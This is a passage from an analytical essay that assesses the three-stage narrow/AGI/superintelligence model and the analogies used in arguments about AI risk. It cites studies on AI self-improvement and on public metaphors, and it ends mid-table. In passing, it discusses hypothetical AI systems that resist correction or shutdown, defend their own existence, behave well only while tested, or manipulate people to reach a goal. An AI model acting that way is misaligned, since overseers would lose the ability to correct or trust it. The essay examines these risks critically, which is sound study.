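A machine reaches the second stage, AGI, when it is as capable as a human, but people disagree about which human and at what tasks. Morris and colleagues collected nine prominent definitions of AGI or something close to it. OpenAI's charter defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter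 Norvig argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many different things. Depending on the definition, then, AGI arrived years ago or is still some way off.

The most detailed attempt to define AGI is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten areas taken from the psychological theory behind most modern intelligence tests, makes each area worth 10% of the total score, and adapts tests designed for people to measure AI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

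The total is less informative than the scores for each ability. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points out of 10 for vision and, like GPT-4, zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". It is an example of uneven capability, in which one system is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Users can easily miss the gaps because developers work around them. For example, a system that can't store new memories can reread the whole record of its earlier work each time, which looks like memory until the record becomes too long.

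Adding up the points also means a system could score 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because it requires them to match such an adult across the full profile. It also finds the definition unclear about whether a system must use these abilities on its own initiative or only when prompted. Google researchers are still trying to make the tests more rigorous. Their *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a new list of the human cognitive abilities an AGI would have to match.

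The boundary of the third stage is just as movable. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to be about ten times faster. A machine as good as a human expert in every field would not meet this standard, even though no person has ever been an expert in every field.

They reply that nobody needs an exact threshold. If intelligence is a continuum, AGI can mean a rough region near the median human and ASI a region far above it, and people can discuss the route between them without agreeing where either begins. That is reasonable for researchers. But the same writers also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, since current systems are superhuman in many respects and lack only breadth. Most primers describe the second stage as a machine about as good as a person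 at everything. Such a machine may never exist, because by the time a system loses its last weakness, it will probably be far better than people at many other things.

### Placing a 2026 system on the three stages

How Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, compares with humans depends heavily on the task. Cunningham and colleagues report that two Anthropic authors compared the decisions that models and human researchers made in AI research. Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, while Claude models released in 2025 had done so 50% of the time. On this evidence it is at or above the human level in a demanding profession. The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 give more mixed results on two kinds of problem that are part of an AI engineer's job. Models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people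 had between 8 and 40 hours, but solved few of the complex debugging problems.

AI's results in mathematics suggest a higher stage. Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements includes two reported by OpenAI: a proof about the breakdown of solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch. Many of the manuscripts, but not all, are in a form that a computer can check. Few human mathematicians could claim anything comparable. But these are the company's own reports, and Genewein and colleagues include the results among things that AI can currently do only with a great deal of money and computing power. Whether AI has reached human level therefore depends on whether it must do the work for no more than a human's wage.

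AI's skill at using a computer the way office workers do suggests a lower stage. Hendrycks and colleagues include a test of speed and accuracy with a mouse, such as drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics, scored zero on it. They also thought that weak visual reasoning limited what AI agents could do in complex digital environments. These results are a year old, and newer models may well do better.

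Even on a single kind of task, whether an AI system matches a person depends on how often it has to succeed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon for 80% success is shorter. A model might therefore count as equal to a person on day-long jobs for someone who can check the work and discard the failures, but only on much shorter jobs for someone who can't.

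Primers still commonly describe all of today's AI as narrow, although Morris and colleagues classified ChatGPT as general in 2023. SlashGear's reason for calling it all narrow is that ChatGPT can't drive a car, Tesla's Autopilot can't compose music and AlphaFold can't hold a conversation. Autopilot and AlphaFold are narrow, but ChatGPT doesn't have to do everything to count as general. SlashGear also says that current systems lack real understanding, but this is close to Searle's question about minds and has nothing to do with the range of tasks a system can do.

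The claim that current AI is narrow can be defended only if "narrow" means "not yet AGI", because the three-stage model puts everything short of AGI in its first stage. Hendrycks and colleagues give a better description: current systems are "narrower than well-educated humans overall" but far smarter on some specific tasks. A primer could say that without becoming harder to read.

### An order is not a timetable

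The order of the stages is right in a trivial sense. An ASI is superhuman at virtually everything, so it is also at least human-level at virtually everything and meets most definitions of AGI. But this follows from the definitions and isn't evidence about whether anyone will build either one.

Genewein and colleagues think progress may continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but also that the current approach may reach its limits by then. They mention the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology". On this view, AGI might have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt. The three-stage model has no place for this view, which accepts the second stage but denies that it has to change everything.

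People can also stop before the later stages. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. SlashGear's own explainer quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people can get most of the benefits they want from narrow AI. On his view, people could reasonably stay at the first stage.

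### Danger before the third stage

Urban treated only superintelligence as a threat to human existence. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could design and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Another could plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. A third could keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. None of these definitions requires the system to be good at most of what people do. The nearly thousand Linux security holes make this more concrete, since the same skill can be used to repair a computer or break into it.

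When capabilities develop unevenly, the order in which they arrive matters. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. The three-stage model can't represent this worry because it has only one rising quantity.

The model's third stage is useful because it gives a separate name to a system that people might not be able to stop. If a narrow system helps someone cause a disaster, the survivors can still switch it off and change the rules. They could not do that with a superintelligence that resisted correction. But readers who learn from the model both that all of today's AI is narrow and that narrow AI can cause only isolated accidents may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to worry about yet.

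### How fast AI could improve AI

SlashGear says the step from AGI to superintelligence "could be extremely quick" and cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it could take less than a year. In Urban's scene, it takes 90 minutes. Both timelines depend on AI improving AI, and by 2026 there was some evidence about how well this works.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something a whole research operation could do, with AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers all contributing, so the process need not look like Turry rewriting her own code. The improvement is recursive when the gains from one round increase the capacity for the next. AI doing a growing share of the research isn't enough to establish this, because progress could still continue at the same pace.

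Vinding doubts that the loop is new. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip maker Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Intel's engineers used its chips to design better chips, then used those to design even better ones. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding argues that this happened because removing one bottleneck reveals another. If there were suddenly a million times as many programmers, hardware and energy would soon limit progress.

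Cunningham and colleagues turn the disagreement into a calculation. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that would become infinite in a finite time, and test something weaker, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. It happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

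- **The return to research:** how much more efficient AI algorithms become, in percentage terms, for each 1% of extra research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability:** this uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise the score by about 0.065 points.
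- **The effect of capability on research:** how much an extra point on the index increases research productivity. This is the number that nobody has measured properly.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to produce another 1% of research effort, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. If the increase is smaller, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and computers.

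Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Productivity growth of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that fourfold increase. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

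This number is uncertain because it combines one model's score with a survey about another, Mythos Preview, and relies on employees' opinions of their own company's product. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But they also think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so in the near future.

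They list several things that could prevent it. Better algorithms may need ever larger computers to show their full benefit, so a jump within hours or days would be implausible even if a machine could think of those algorithms instantly. Easy improvements may run out, and high-quality data may be scarce. AI could also become extremely good at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as making code run faster, but stay mediocre at work where success is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It fits the three-stage model particularly badly, because a machine could then help improve AI very quickly without having reached AGI.

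Forecasts differ widely. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple its pace by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave it 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI might not set off an intelligence explosion. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the acceleration can fade even when AI research is fully automated, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Good, by contrast, wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

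The 2026 evidence is therefore stronger than one would have expected from Muehlhauser's 2015 reply, but it does not support a jump that takes hours. A primer could fairly state that AI is already speeding up AI research, and that nobody knows whether the effect will become strong enough to sustain itself.

### What the model does well

The three names do separate the systems people use from the systems the argument is about. Someone who hears that AI could end humanity and pictures a phone assistant will find the claim absurd. Learning that it refers to a different, hypothetical kind of machine lets them judge the actual claim, though it doesn't make the claim true. The vague boundaries between the stages hardly matter for this purpose, because a phone assistant is far from any of them.

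The model also makes it easy to see that human ability need not be the upper limit. Genewein and colleagues think that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. Even a machine only as clever as one person could do things that no person can, because people can copy it exactly, with everything it has learned, and run it faster on better hardware. One copy can also pass on what it learns to all the others. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply usable computing power by about ten each year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to replace each copy running today with more copies than there are people. They don't claim that the trend will last, and their employer is trying to build these systems.

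Board games provide a small real example. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and became superhuman at each in less than 24 hours of practice. Human level was clearly no barrier to it. Vinding points out that those hours came after decades of work on hardware and algorithms, and that AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, which was already far better than any human.

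## The main analogies and how far each holds

The names of the three stages identify which machine the argument is about, but not how people would fare once it existed. Primers mostly explain that by analogy, and their critics mostly answer with analogies of their own. Judging these analogies requires some idea of how people understand comparisons.

### How an analogy works

The most influential account of analogy is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which uses the example of comparing a battery to a reservoir. The comparison works because both store energy and release it to power something else, and it doesn't matter whether they have similar shapes or sizes.

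Gentner's account depends on the difference between attributes and relations. An attribute describes one thing, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more things, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). Relations can also connect other relations, as in CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)]. Someone who hears that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system does three things:

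1. Match the objects. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to the electron.
2. Drop the attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. Carry over the relations, preferring those that belong to a connected system.

This preference, which Gentner calls systematicity, explains why people carry over "more massive than" but not "hotter than", although the sun is both. Only the difference in mass helps explain why the planet orbits the sun. The two pull on each other with the same force, so the planet, which is lighter, accelerates more and circles the sun.

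People also carry over relations that they know from the source but have never checked in the target. In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) calls these "candidate inferences" and stresses that they are not guaranteed to be correct. For example, a pupil who compares the atom to the solar system may infer that electrons travel in neat orbits, which follows from the analogy but is false.

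People are also bad at finding the right source for an analogy. In one experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to argue by analogy about a situation with the same structure as a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when it didn't. This may be why people so often bring up killer robots when they talk about dangerous AI. *Jurassic Park*, in which a company loses control of what it has made, is closer to the structure of the argument.

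An analogy can illustrate a claim or serve as evidence for it. Comparing the atom to the solar system only illustrates the atom, because physicists' evidence for electrons doesn't come from planets. But when a drug poisons rats, that is evidence that it may poison people, because rat and human bodies work in similar ways. An analogy is evidence only if what causes the outcome in one case is also present in the other. Writers on superintelligence often offer an illustration that readers then take as evidence.

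### A message from the aliens

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity. In the version given in the TIME article *Stuart Russell*, the email reads "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years", and the aliens get an automatic reply that humanity is "currently out of office".

Under Gentner's steps, the aliens correspond to superintelligent machines, the email to AI researchers' forecasts and declared plans, and the automatic reply to the lack of preparation. The spaceships are discarded. The rest forms a connected argument that the newcomers will be more capable than people and may not want what people want, so mistakes will be hard to correct after they arrive, and people should therefore prepare beforehand. But readers will also carry over other relations from the story, and several of them don't fit.

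| In the story | In the case of AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The aliens announce their arrival decades ahead | Researchers openly say what they are trying to build | Partly: there is notice, but no date |
| The aliens are far more capable than people | So is a superintelligence, by definition | Yes |
| Nobody knows what the aliens want | Nobody knows how to specify a machine's aims completely | Partly |
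| The aliens come from elsewhere | People design and train the machines | No |
| The whole fleet lands at once | Companies release AI in versions and can test each one | No, unless there is an intelligence explosion |
| Nobody on Earth can call off the landing | People could decide not to build the machines | No |

The mismatch over the date is small. Russell called the arrival of superintelligence "inherently unpredictable", as the economist Robin Hanson notes in his Overcoming Bias review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, and put his own timeline at about eighty years. The email would have matched his view better if it had said that the aliens might come at any time this century.

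The analogy with aliens fits less well than it seems to when it is used to show that a machine's aims may be unknown. Aliens would have aims of their own, whereas Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, worries about a machine that pursues exactly the objective people gave it, when they have stated that objective incompletely. Its makers might know very well what the machine was for, but not what it would do to achieve its objective.

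The most serious mismatch between AI and an alien invasion is that people make AI. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, a post on a personal blog, objects that humans will have chances to shape AI that they would never get with an alien civilisation. A defender of the analogy can reply that testing today's version of an AI system tells us about a later version only if the two behave alike, and that a system with something to hide would have a reason to behave well during tests. That is a fair point about testing, but it doesn't make people as helpless as they are in the alien story. TIME points out that Russell spent the first half of his career hastening the arrival of the AI that the aliens represent.

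The story is meant to counter the idea that a distant danger can wait, and Russell's less vivid asteroid comparison does this with fewer unintended implications. He asks whether people would wait until 2068 to start work if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. The asteroid has no mind, aims or fleet, so the comparison supports only the point about lead time. Russell used it against the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. His Mars comparison fits better than Ng's in one respect, because people are putting great effort into building superintelligent machines.

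Hinton's version of the alien analogy is more alarming than Russell's. According to *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns*, a newsletter's summary of an interview, Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thinks people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. Russell's aliens never say why they are coming, but an invasion fleet is hostile by definition, so Hinton's version assumes what the argument about AI has to show.

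### Gorillas and ants

Comparisons with animals support the claim that whoever is more intelligent gets control. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide. Russell uses chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that this does little to help the chimpanzees.

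The gorilla analogy holds in linking a large difference in ability to a large difference in power, but the history behind it doesn't carry over to AI. Gorillas did not design people, select them for helpfulness or keep a way to switch them off. People also displaced gorillas by taking their land, and a machine might have other goals. The German AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber used ants to make this point. In a 2016 discussion on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, a reader quoted him as saying that people are far more intelligent than ants and still leave nearly all of them alone, apart from "the few that invade our homes". Another reader answered that ants are useful to people and that humans might be the only serious threat to a superintelligence. Schmidhuber's exception also weakens his argument, because it shows that people kill ants that get in their way without feeling any hostility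 towards them.

In *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton states the principle without using animals. He asks an interviewer how many cases he knows of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one, and the interviewer says zero. His evidence is a pattern across many cases, but every case is an animal that evolved to look after itself and its relatives, and nobody has built a superintelligence to compare with them. Hinton's remedy is to give AI something like maternal instincts, because mothers are the only model he knows of powerful beings that care for weaker ones. If that could work, the fate of the weaker party depends on what the stronger one wants as well as on the difference in intelligence.

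### Cats, emus and a lazy roommate

In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used animal analogies to challenge the case for worrying about superintelligence. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than a cat but could not have made one do what he wanted, and that emus outmanoeuvred the Australian army when it tried to massacre them in the 1930s. He also said the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. If these cases are typical, intelligence need not bring control or ambition.

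MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published the following year, paraphrases 22 of his arguments and answers each one, often with another comparison. MIRI argues that an AI that needed a cat put in a carrier could hire someone online, and that people are easier to manage than cats because they respond to reasons, wages and blackmail. The emus won a battle, but repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. MIRI partly accepts the point about the roommate. It might be possible to design AI with similarly limited ambitions, but companies can make more money from systems that solve more problems, and telling a machine to maximise something is easier than specifying laziness.

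Some replies do more than offer a competing anecdote, because they identify exactly which relation in the analogy fails to carry over. Cegłowski argued that people can't improve their own brains by surgery and then repeat the process with the better brain. MIRI replied that software can, because a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart. Cegłowski also argued that children need years of contact with the world to become intelligent. MIRI replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, about as many as Britain's National Health Service has in 3.6 hours. By this calculation, a machine trained on one year of the service's data would have some 50,000 years of experience. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison holds only if a machine learns as much from the record of a consultation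 as a doctor does from conducting one.

The emu and rat examples don't establish anything about AI. MIRI's reply offers a good test of whether an argument is useful, though MIRI applied it to Cegłowski's comparison of AI worriers to religious believers. A useful argument should be easier to make if its conclusion is true than if it is false. These examples fail that test because the emus beat the army and people learned to poison rats whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, and it is easy to find animal examples that support either side.

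At the end, MIRI lists five propositions and says it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any of them. The propositions are that a system can become more powerful without becoming kinder, that more computing ability gives more power, that self-improvement can compound with doubling times closer to weeks than to years, that companies have strong reasons to build autonomous agents, and that empathy depends on special features of the human brain. None of them mentions an animal, which suggests that MIRI's comparisons were illustrations it could have done without. The propositions can also be checked against what happens in AI. For example, the 2026 estimates by Cunningham and colleagues do not support doublings every few weeks.

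### Evolution and what people want

The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training that rewards one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Natural selection rewarded the passing on of genes. It produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, which used to serve that end, but who now buy artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. Developers similarly adjust a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it, so it may acquire an aim that was merely correlated with high scores in training.

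Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely heavily on this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the title leads readers to expect evidence and that the book gives them vague theory, illustrated with "lengthy parables and analogies". (They have a stake in the matter, since critics tell them that their own work in AI will destroy the world.)

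One of the more specific objections to the evolution analogy is that an AI system is trained and then released into new surroundings, while every human brain does most of its learning in its own lifetime. A hunter-gatherer and a modern shopper are therefore more like the products of two separate training runs than like one trained system in two settings. On this view, the taste for ice cream shows that different training gives different results, not that a trained system goes astray when its surroundings change.

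Another objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can look for behaviour they dislike and train against it, which makes them more like dog breeders than natural selection. Evolution had no foresight and could not adjust people's desires in response to the invention of contraceptives.

Defenders can concede both points and still keep part of their argument, because they need the comparison only to refute the assumption that a mind will want whatever its training rewarded, and one clear counterexample is enough for that. Breeders, like developers, also select on the behaviour they can see, so a dog that steals food only when nobody is looking will pass. But the single case of evolution can't show how often training goes wrong, or how badly. It is therefore decent evidence that the problem is possible, but not that it will kill everyone.

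### Genies, King Midas and paperclips

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the wish came true exactly as he stated it, so his food turned to gold too. His story, Muehlhauser and Helm's genie and the paperclip machine all illustrate what a powerful agent can do with a badly chosen goal. The evolution story illustrates a different mistake, in which the mind ends up with a goal that nobody stated.

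The analogy holds in that the more powerful an agent is, the more harm can come from whatever its goal leaves out, so an incomplete goal that makes a weak machine a nuisance could make a strong one a catastrophe. The paperclip version adds that the goal may be trivial. *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), excerpted on Hot Air, describes an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Russell's more ordinary example is that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses that are divisible by 17.

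The genie takes wishes literally, and here the analogy fits modern systems worst, because a chatbot usually works out what a clumsy request was meant to achieve. Russell reports a stronger version of this objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the program might understand this and still not count those problems as problems, because its goal didn't mention them. The reply is logically sound, but it leaves open whether developers will build systems that understand what people want and pursue something else.

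In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI offers the more familiar comparison of a corporation that has the simple goal of maximising its value but pursues it in very complicated ways. Readers know that such a company can pollute a river without malice. They also know that it faces courts, competitors and inspectors, whereas the paperclip machine faces no opposition in most retellings.

Caplan's response to Yudkowsky shows that a reader can accept the paperclip analogy completely and remain unworried about AI. Yudkowsky had set out his case in four steps and asked Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan answered "Agree" to the step that contains the paperclip machine, but he rejected the next step, that AI might gain ability very rapidly, and the conclusion. He thought that AI not being "automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice.

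### The chess opponent

An amateur who plays a grandmaster or a modern chess program can't predict the moves but can predict the result. People use this comparison to respond when asked to explain in detail how a superintelligence could win. Russell uses Go in the same way. He writes that people who would "just switch it off" can no more do that than beat the program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares.

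The game analogy holds for skill at finding better moves than the opponent, but not for the equal start or the agreed rules. A large enough head start lets the weaker player win, as it did for the Go program of 1997, and people would already control the power stations, data centres and armies at the start of any conflict with AI. The off switch is also outside the game, so AlphaGo could not have stopped anyone from unplugging it.

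MIRI could defend the chess analogy with the same answer it gives about the cat. An internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers and hire staff, so humans' head start shrinks as people connect AI systems to more of the economy. But chess players want opposite things because the rules require it. The analogy can only be about who would win a contest, and whether a superintelligence would oppose people at all is a separate question.

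### Bombs, viruses and races

People usually compare AI to nuclear weapons and pandemics to argue that governments should prioritise it as a danger to the whole world. A 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives mentions both. The nuclear comparison holds for the possible scale of the harm and for the difficulty that no country wants to disarm alone. But unlike AI, nuclear weapons have no use in ordinary work, don't act by themselves and can't be downloaded. Making Science Public (2024), a blog on the language of science, quotes an objection that "nuke-inspired regulation" won't stop people from building powerful AI but will protect technology companies from competition. Supporters can reply that training the largest systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count much as they count centrifuges. That reply is weaker if better algorithms let people train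 equally powerful systems with fewer chips.

Nuclear power instead supports the claim, which even AI enthusiasts might accept, that a bad accident can deprive people of most of a technology's benefits. Russell notes that the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 as it did just before the Chernobyl disaster. The analogy also shows that working on safety does not mean opposing the technology, since nuclear safety engineers are not "against electricity". It does not support the claim that AI could cause extinction, because people survived Chernobyl and could learn from it. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell reports that the head of one AI company considers a disaster on that scale the best anyone can hope for, because nothing less would lead to regulation.

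Unlike a bomb, a virus copies itself and crosses borders without anyone deciding to send it. Software can do the same, and in both cases it is cheaper to prepare before an outbreak than to respond after one. But a virus doesn't plan, and scientists can use the record of past epidemics to estimate how often new ones occur. No such record exists for superintelligence, so the analogy can support an argument for preparation but not a numerical estimate of the risk.

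People compare AI development to a race between nations to argue that their country must build superintelligence quickly or a rival will build it first. The pressure on each side is real, and Russell describes the same pressure on companies, whose chief executives expect to lose their jobs if they slow down. But the analogy may not hold for the prize, because a country that built a system it could not control would have won nothing. In his 2021 BBC lectures, summarised in the BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, Russell also argued that competing for control of general-purpose AI is as futile as arguing over who has more digital copies of a newspaper, since one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else. This comparison fails for military power, which is relative, so a government might care a great deal about having a powerful system a year before its rival.

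### A tool, a normal technology or a parrot

People who think the danger is exaggerated have their own comparisons, and these deserve the same treatment.

Calling AI a tool implies that it has no aims and that its users and makers are responsible for what it does. This is true of a hammer and of most of the narrow programs on Urban's list, such as spam filters. The comparison becomes less accurate as systems take on whole jobs, because they decide on the next step and a hammer does not. Its defenders can argue that an autopilot also chooses its own steps and everyone still considers it equipment, and that treating AI as more than a tool lets companies blame the machine. This is a good argument about who should be liable for damage, but it doesn't show that the tool will always do what its owner intends. Russell quotes a cruder version he has heard at conferences, that calculators are superhuman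 at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. But calculators lack general ability and goals, the two features that matter in the argument about superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with "normal technology" is mainly about speed. In the classic case of electricity, factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt the factories around electric power. The analogy holds for the gap between inventing a technology and reorganising work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect advanced AI to spread slowly, and think people can keep control of it without first solving the alignment problem.

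Unlike most of the comparisons above, this one is openly an argument from evidence, and many cases support it. It is unclear whether AI will follow the same pattern. Software spreads without new wiring, and AI might do some of the reorganising itself, whereas electricity never helped anyone redesign a factory. Defenders of the analogy reply that the delay in medicine or law comes from safety rules, liability and the need for trust, which more capable software doesn't remove. That seems right about hospitals, but it is less reassuring about AI research, where a company can adopt its own product on the day it is ready.

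The "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. It supports the claim that a language model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without understanding any of them. These models do begin their training by predicting the next piece of text. The analogy fails because a parrot can only repeat what it has heard, whereas AI had produced new mathematical proofs by 2026. Gentner's encyclopedia entry reports conflicting evidence from earlier models. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3 did quite well on a set of analogy problems. A year later, Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT models did substantially worse than people on problems that were not in the training data, which is consistent with the analogy.

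In the abstract of his talk *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton calls the parrot theory a "crazy idea" and lists it among the things he will address while speculating on why the public isn't more frightened of AI. Defenders of the parrot analogy can reply that it was a warning against trusting fluent text, and that warning remains sound whatever the model can prove. But the analogy is no reason to be calm about dangerous actions. If a model connected to a computer predicts the commands a skilled hacker would type, those commands do the same damage whether or not the model understands them.

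### What each comparison implies about rules

The choice of analogy also affects what people think should be done about AI. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) cites a 2024 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell to support the view that metaphors for AI shape whether people trust it too much or use it too little, and whether they fear it needlessly or fail to guard against its risks. For instance, someone who thinks of a chatbot as a calculator has no reason to check its answers and would see little point in a law requiring such checks.

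Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a report on AI policy, applies the idea to government in much more detail. He collects 55 comparisons and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what its side effects are. For each one, he lists what it brings to policymakers' attention. Several of them are the comparisons already discussed:

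| Comparison | What it brings to policymakers' attention |
|---|---|
| Alien | Inhumanity, incomprehensibility, deception |
| Optimiser (the paperclip machine is an extreme case) | The wrong targets, and ways of gaming a measure |
| Nuclear weapons | Rivalry between states, proliferation |
| Tool | Reliability and engineering |
| Electricity | Effects across every industry, and who gets the gains |
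| Stochastic parrot | Bias, mimicry, basic limits |

No row is false, but a government that relied on only one would miss something. Maas gives the example of calling AI a "product", which suggests that product safety law is enough, but that law doesn't deal with risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. He doesn't want policymakers to give up analogies, and doubts that they could. Anyone who says that AI systems will be "born" into human society, for example, is already comparing them to children.

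Maas also says a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, but this is too generous once somebody draws a conclusion from the metaphor. In the lawsuits over AI image generators, artists' lawyers called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Critics replied that the programs store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Whether the copies exist is a question of fact, and a judge who accepted the collage metaphor without checking could decide the case on a false inference.

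The effects of accepting or rejecting an analogy can last for decades. In the early 1950s, official Soviet ideology rejected the comparison between people and machines and held that computers were "tools to think with", not thinking machines. According to Maas, this held back the whole field, which the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise under the name of AI until 1987. In the United States, another comparison now matters for companies' legal liability. American law protects online services from liability for what their users write. A company whose chatbot gets facts wrong may share some of that protection if courts treat the chatbot like a search engine, but it could have to pay for the errors if they treat the chatbot as the author of its answers.

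## How the public pictures AI, and what polls on superintelligence measure

People arguing for a position chose most of the comparisons discussed so far. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues collected comparisons from the general public instead for *From tools to thieves* (2025). In each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans through the research website Prolific and asked them, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?"

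### Tools, brains and genies

Participants finished the sentence "AI is like" in their own words and gave a reason. The researchers told them that accuracy didn't matter, blocked pasting, and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers got similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted most of the answers into 50 groups. The researchers read these groups and merged the ones with a common theme. For instance, they put "stringing together ideas" with a chef who combines ingredients. This left 20 groups, which cover about nine in ten answers.

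| Share of answers | What people compared AI to |
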